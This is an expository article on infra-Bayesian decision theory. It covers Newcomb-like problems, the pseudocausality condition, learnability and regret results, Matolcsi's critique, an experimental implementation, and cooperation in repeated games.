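In 2019, Kosoy had to let the agent precommit, which infra-Bayesian theory makes unnecessary. Each environment contains a complete policy, including the agent's response to tails, so Omega's payment can depend on that response. After the coin lands tails, the update rule still counts the value of the heads branch, so the agent keeps to its plan.

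### When nothing exposes a false prediction

The construction fails on transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor when Omega decides whether to fill box B by predicting what the agent would do on seeing it full. Suppose the agent would take only box B on seeing it full, but Murphy picks an environment in which Omega predicts that it would take both boxes. Omega then leaves box B empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction and never reaches Nirvana.

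A policy now has to specify what the agent does on seeing a full box and what it does on seeing an empty one.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Worst case under the hypothesis | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take only B | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take only B | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $0 | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

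Two policies tie for the best worst-case payoff, so the maximin rule gives the agent no reason to choose one over the other, even though one earns a thousand times as much.

This problem violates a condition that Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality. Kosoy told AXRP that under this condition, what happens must not depend on the agent's choices in a situation that has probability zero. Gelb states the condition exactly for a problem with a known best policy. At least one optimal policy P must be such that any other policy is also optimal if everything that can happen under that other policy is consistent with P's choices. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that always takes both boxes finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000. An agent with the second policy in the table would also take both boxes on seeing an empty box, but always taking both boxes isn't optimal.

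A perfect predictor doesn't always cause this trouble. Suppose Omega instead leaves box B empty if and only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing B empty. If Omega wrongly expects this of an agent that would take only box B, the agent finds B empty and can expose the false prediction by taking only B. According to Appel, the construction works when the agent accepts a loss in a bad situation so that the situation won't arise, but fails when the agent has to give something up in a good situation so that it can arise.

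Kosoy suggested on AXRP that pseudocausality could be a test of which problems are fair. In 2019 she doubted that counterfactual mugging was fair, but it passes this test, as do the original Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail. A defender of UDT may still see the condition as a limitation, since transparent Newcomb fails the test but gives UDT no difficulty. One reader took this failure as a sign that the theory looks for actions that do well across a probability distribution and misses what logically follows from the agent's program. Kosoy saw some truth in this, because an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn and can't be a "god-given system of logical relationships".

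### Three repairs and a theorem

The 2020 posts describe several ways to handle the perfect predictor. The simplest is to assume a little noise, so that Omega sometimes errs or the agent sometimes acts at random. A mispredicted agent then has some chance of reaching the situation that exposes the error, and any chance of an infinite reward is enough to deter Murphy from choosing a wrong prediction. If the reward is bounded, a small chance of it may not be enough in a single round.

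The noise can't be reduced to zero. While the chance of error is positive, a false prediction has infinite expected value for the agent, but at zero the value drops to the payoff when box B is empty. Kosoy and Appel's second repair gives Nirvana an infinitesimal probability, which is smaller than any positive real number but still enough for Murphy to avoid it.

The third is to use an acausal hypothesis, which specifies the possible results separately for each policy and need not consist of ordinary environments. In transparent Newcomb, box B is full under every policy of taking only that box when it is full, so Murphy has no false prediction to choose. Aryal and colleagues take a similar approach in their experiments, where the agent's evaluation can depend directly on its policy. They report that their agent also behaves optimally in Death in Damascus.

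Kosoy and Appel proved that acausal hypotheses reproduce a maximin form of UDT. For any set S of environments that may respond to the agent's whole policy, the policies that an infra-Bayesian agent considers best are exactly those with the highest worst-case expected utility across S. If S contains a single environment, the agent does what UDT recommends. The theorem requires that changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect on the present. It therefore allows an Omega that fills the box if it expects the agent to one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not an Omega that fills it only if the agent will one-box forever.

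This is a result about representation. The theorist correctly specifies how outcomes depend on the agent's policy, and the theorem guarantees that the agent uses this information properly. Appel called such an analysis "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis and doesn't establish whether the agent could learn it.

The Nirvana reward can be infinite or bounded. An infinite reward deters Murphy from every false prediction that the agent has some chance of exposing, which is why the 2020 posts use it to reproduce UDT. But it complicates the mathematics, because an infinite quantity can enter the constant b during an update. A bounded version, in which Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward for ever, is simpler and fits more closely with learning theory. It covers fewer problems, though, because it may not deter Murphy from a false prediction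 that the agent could expose only very rarely or in the distant future.

### EDT in disguise, and the case for pessimism

A reader of an informal introduction to the theory objected that the Nirvana construction looked like EDT with zero probability assigned to every world in which Omega is wrong. The introduction's author agreed that the two match in Newcomb's problem but said they differ in counterfactual mugging, where an EDT agent refuses to pay once it has seen tails, while an infra-Bayesian agent still counts the heads branch and pays.

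That reply distinguishes the theory from EDT but not from UDT, which also pays. Another reader asked why not just combine ordinary Bayesian beliefs with UDT. The answer has to come from realizability, since an infra-Bayesian agent can know how much each policy guarantees without specifying Omega's prediction.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for his Alignment Newsletter, doubted that anything in it required worst-case reasoning. He proposed a reversed version in which the agent assumes the best case and a false prediction brings infinitely negative reward. An imagined ally would then avoid false predictions, just as Murphy does, and Kosoy agreed that the agent would still one-box.

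She preferred the worst case because it provides a guarantee. If an agent can learn a class of hypotheses and one of them is true of its environment, then as γ approaches 1 the agent earns at least the amount that hypothesis guarantees. Best-case reasoning provides no such guarantee. An agent that assumed the best case could one-box in Newcomb's problem and get the right amount of money, but still do badly wherever the part of the world it can't model is unfavorable.

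## What has been shown about learning in these problems, and what do critics say?

Appel was more interested in whether an agent could learn a Newcomb-like problem by facing it repeatedly if it started with a broad prior rather than the right hypothesis.

Three claims about a problem such as counterfactual mugging are easy to confuse. The theory can represent the problem if one of its hypotheses describes it correctly. An agent can learn the problem if it starts with many hypotheses, including the correct one, and ends up doing about as well as if it had known which was correct. It can learn the problem efficiently if this takes a realistic number of rounds and a realistic amount of computation. The constructions with Nirvana and with contradictions show only that the theory can represent these problems.

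### Which hypotheses an agent can learn

Kosoy and Appel define regret for hypotheses that leave part of the world open. Let V(π, H) be what policy π earns on average in the worst case that hypothesis H allows. The regret of π under H is

R(π, H) = max over π* of V(π*, H) − V(π, H).

A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each time discount γ, whose regret under every hypothesis in the class tends to zero as γ approaches 1. This definition compares the agent's results with what a hypothesis guarantees, which may be much less than the agent could have achieved in the actual world.

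Some classes of hypotheses are not learnable. Suppose that under one hypothesis, an agent that goes left on its first move gets permanent bliss and one that goes right gets permanent misery, while another hypothesis reverses the two. No policy has low regret under both.

Kosoy and Appel proved that an agent can learn any learnable class without a specially designed policy, by giving every hypothesis some prior weight and choosing the policy with the best weighted average of worst-case values. Since the class is learnable, some family of policies makes the average regret approach zero, and the optimal policy's average regret can't be higher. If that average is 0.0001, regret under a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1% is at most 0.01, and this bound shrinks as the average does.

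David Matolcsi, who studied the theory for three and a half months on a research fellowship, set out what was known about learnable classes in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). His simplest case is a row of slot machines. Each hypothesis sets limits on the machines' odds, and Murphy picks the odds within those limits for each play. The agent plays whichever machine has paid best on average so far and tries the others less and less often. If the true hypothesis guarantees 40 cents a play on some machine, that machine's average will not stay below 40 cents. The agent prefers another machine only while its average is higher, and Murphy can raise that average only by making the machine pay out.

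Kosoy proved a broader result for worlds with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. Her theorem covers hypotheses made of ordinary probability distributions. The original Newcomb's problem reduces to a world of that kind, in which one-boxing fills the box. Counterfactual mugging can't be reduced this way, because its model needs branches that disappear when the agent contradicts the prediction.

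For problems that start afresh in every round, Kosoy pointed to a cruder method, in which the agent treats each complete policy as a slot machine and applies Exp3, a standard algorithm for machines whose payouts an adversary may control. She dismissed this as "blind trial and error" because it ignores every regularity in the world. It also scales badly, since an agent with two options in each of twenty situations has more than a million policies to try. By then she had obtained regret bounds for the slot-machine case that resemble the classical ones. In the discussion of Matolcsi's work, she said that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good bound for the models that counterfactual mugging requires, though she thought it very likely that one exists.

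### From the model to the actual predictor

An infra-Bayesian agent optimises against Murphy, but its earnings depend on the real Omega. A theorem in Gelb's 2025 series shows that if a problem satisfies pseudocausality, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee in the infra-Bayesian model converges to the lowest loss possible in the original problem as γ approaches 1. Any family of policies that becomes optimal for the model in this limit also becomes optimal for the original problem. So if the model belongs to a learnable class and the agent gives it some prior weight, the agent's results approach the best possible.

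In XOR blackmail, the model's worst-case losses already match the actual average losses after a single round. If an infestation has a loss of 1 and paying the blackmailer a loss of 0.001, the worst-case and average losses are both 0.01 for refusing and 0.01099 for paying.

Suppose the predictor in transparent Newcomb is slightly unreliable. Omega always fills box B if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise fills it by mistake 1% of the time. A one-boxer and a two-boxer both take both boxes when B is empty. When B is full, the one-boxer takes only B, and so earns $1,000,000 a round. The two-boxer still takes both, and averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

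Gelb's model assigns a loss of 0 to $1,001,000, about 0.001 to $1,000,000, and about 0.999 to $1,000. Murphy can have Omega expect two-boxing from both the one-boxer and the two-boxer. In a single round, box B is then empty 99% of the time, and both agents leave with $1,000. In the remaining 1%, the two-boxer collects everything and has no loss. The one-boxer contradicts the prediction, so its branch disappears and also adds no loss. Both agents have an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.989, so one-boxing does no better than two-boxing in a single round of this model.

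When the game is repeated, a contradiction removes the whole history in which it occurs, including the losses from every other round. If Murphy mispredicts the one-boxer in all n rounds, only 0.99ⁿ of the probability remains, and the average loss per round is 0.999 × 0.99ⁿ. The two-boxer never contradicts the prediction, so its loss stays at 0.989. With enough rounds, Murphy does better against the one-boxer by mispredicting only some of the time, and with still more rounds, by never mispredicting.

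| Rounds | One-boxer, if Omega always expects two-boxing | One-boxer, worst case | Two-boxer, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

The one-boxer is ahead from the second round, but its guarantee takes far longer to approach its actual earnings. Over 1,000 rounds, Murphy's best plan is still to mispredict about a hundred times. The guarantee takes even longer to approach earnings when Omega is more reliable. If Omega is perfect, the factor 0.99 becomes 1, so repetition never helps.

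### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. The agent had nothing to learn in their Newcomb experiment, which tests only how it represents the problem and chooses between the acts. Its switch to one-boxing at 55% accuracy follows from the payoffs. With accuracy α, an agent that always one-boxes finds $10 in the opaque box with probability α and earns 10α on average. An agent that always two-boxes finds the $10 with probability 1 − α and earns 1 + 10(1 − α) = 11 − 10α on average. The two averages are equal at α = 0.55, where every mixture of the two acts also earns the same. With the traditional payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the switch would come at 0.5005.

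The agent does learn in another of their experiments, which has no predictor. One of two slot machines pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, each play of the better-paying machine also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which machine pays better but none to whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents with different priors about the risk.

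| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian with the right prior in dangerous worlds and does far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution hurts its performance. It lost 39.6, almost as much as the 40 it would have lost by playing the worse machine on every turn.

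Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds remain linear, so total regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. They measure regret against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world, which is a harder standard than the worst-case guarantee in Kosoy and Appel's definition. Their result is therefore consistent with the learnability theorems, but it shows how much an agent can lose while meeting its guarantee.

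### Matolcsi and the hot stove

Matolcsi had already made this gap his main technical complaint. In early 2023 he published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism. He found surprisingly few results for the amount of mathematics, and he doubted that real AI systems would resemble any idealised agent closely enough for the theory to help. In a more technical companion piece, he judged the general guarantees "pretty weak", though he thought the theory might bring researchers closer to good ones.

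Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It has no model of the weather or of the coins it finds, so it assumes the worst about both. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. It is now doing better than its hypotheses guarantee, so it could burn its hand without falling below the guarantee. Low regret therefore doesn't rule out touching the stove.

A hypothesis that explains enough of the good luck removes the problem. Matolcsi considers a sequence in which a bad event happens on every day whose number is square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. A useful hypothesis is that nothing bad happens on days divisible by 4 or 9. Under this hypothesis, Murphy could cause bad events on two thirds of days, compared with about 61% in the actual sequence. If the agent habitually made a costly mistake whenever it saw the square-free pattern, Murphy would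 give up those few extra bad days to exploit the habit. An agent with low regret under this hypothesis therefore can't have that habit. A classical agent that knows only finite-state models lacks this protection, because each of those models makes a long run of the pattern extremely unlikely.

Hypotheses that cover good luck in general are harder to find. One proposed rule is that everything unrelated to the stove causes an average loss of at most some fixed amount. Matolcsi asks over what period the agent should take the average. Ever-longer runs of good and bad days would eventually violate any rule about a fixed period. A rule about the agent's whole discounted life would have to depend on γ, but the definition of learnability requires hypotheses that stay the same as γ changes.

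Kosoy first answered that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, as early chemists were when they did things that looked foolish. When Matolcsi objected that his agent had already learned about the stove, she accepted that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching it, but argued that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. She proposed a stricter standard, convergence to a policy that stays optimal when the world is slightly noisy, but withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true of the same world without sharing an optimal policy. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, since there is always some way that touching it might help.

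### Does the agent discover anything about Omega?

A reader of the review doubted that the theory contributes anything to Newcomb's problem. The modeller assigns infinite value to the cases in which Omega is wrong, which makes the agent ignore them, and the reader argued that the modeller could just as well cross them out by hand. The reader concluded that "we just got out what we put in", and thought the theory's failure on transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor showed this.

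Kosoy replied that the theory no longer needs Nirvana. She argued mainly that it should be compared with classical RL, since CDT and EDT ignore learning. A classical RL agent succeeds in the original Newcomb's problem but doesn't reach the best reward in arbitrary repeated Newcomb-like games. An infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it if the game is pseudocausal. She added that this describes a standard for agents to meet and is not yet a concrete algorithm.

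Under her reply, the modeller still has to decide that a contradiction counts in the agent's favour, but the same rule serves for every problem, and experience then determines which hypotheses matter. Kosoy has argued elsewhere that the real difficulty is finding rich classes of hypotheses that an agent can learn from a reasonable amount of data. Classical classes build in a particular causal structure, and no Bayesian model with that structure fits repeated XOR blackmail or repeated counterfactual mugging. Matolcsi counted the work on Newcomb's problem among the few results that answer a question outsiders might ask, though he said he hadn't examined it deeply.

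Kosoy leaned towards saying that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed against the perfect predictor. The best policy in that case specifies what an agent does after an observation that its hypothesis rules out entirely. A learner that makes such an observation has to discard the hypothesis, and can't keep following a policy based on it. The reader expected learning agents to overcome such difficulties, but Kosoy suspected that there was "a literal impossibility theorem lurking there".

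She then corrected herself, saying that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a variant she developed for agents that belong to the world they reason about, would one-box in a repeated version of this problem. It still differs from UDT in other problems. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons before playing, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box after pressing either. A UDT agent one-boxes, but a physicalist agent might not, because it may regard a version of itself that pressed the other button as somebody else. Kosoy said that the learning theory of this variant had yet to be worked out.

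### Cooperation between learning agents

In 2019 Kosoy was unsure how to handle cooperation between agents that reason about each other. Each agent is part of the other's environment, and neither can hold a complete model of the other, so realizability fails for both.

In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent can guarantee itself at least 1 a round by always defecting, and an infra-Bayesian agent that learns the rules will average at least that much. Kosoy called this result disappointing. By the folk theorem of game theory, patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs above the guaranteed level as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The guarantee is therefore compatible with almost any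 outcome between constant defection and full cooperation, and the agent can meet it without learning how the other player thinks.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It is an equilibrium among patient players, but so is constant defection, so it doesn't settle whether players will cooperate. If both players know when the game will end, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

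Kosoy later announced a stronger result, which she calls infra-Bayesian haggling, in which agents converge to Pareto-efficient outcomes, where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. This excludes mutual defection in the example, since both players prefer mutual cooperation. She had not written out a full proof, and expected hypotheses that involve chance to be difficult to handle. The result also depends on assumptions about the learning algorithm that she called non-trivial and not yet fully understood. The agents still don't seem to model each other's thinking, and appear to try things until something works.

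A reader asked why Kosoy studied repeated games, when much of the appeal of UDT and FDT is that they recommend cooperation in a single encounter. Part of her answer drew on Demski's idea that an agent thinking about a one-time game can play it many times in its head, so that every game is in a sense repeated. She said a framework she was developing, in which agents learn from thought experiments as well as from events, would extend haggling to one-time games. It doesn't yet cover agents that meet once, can read each other's source code, and must first learn from encounters with many others what source code means. Kosoy believed a solution exists but had only vague ideas of what it would be.
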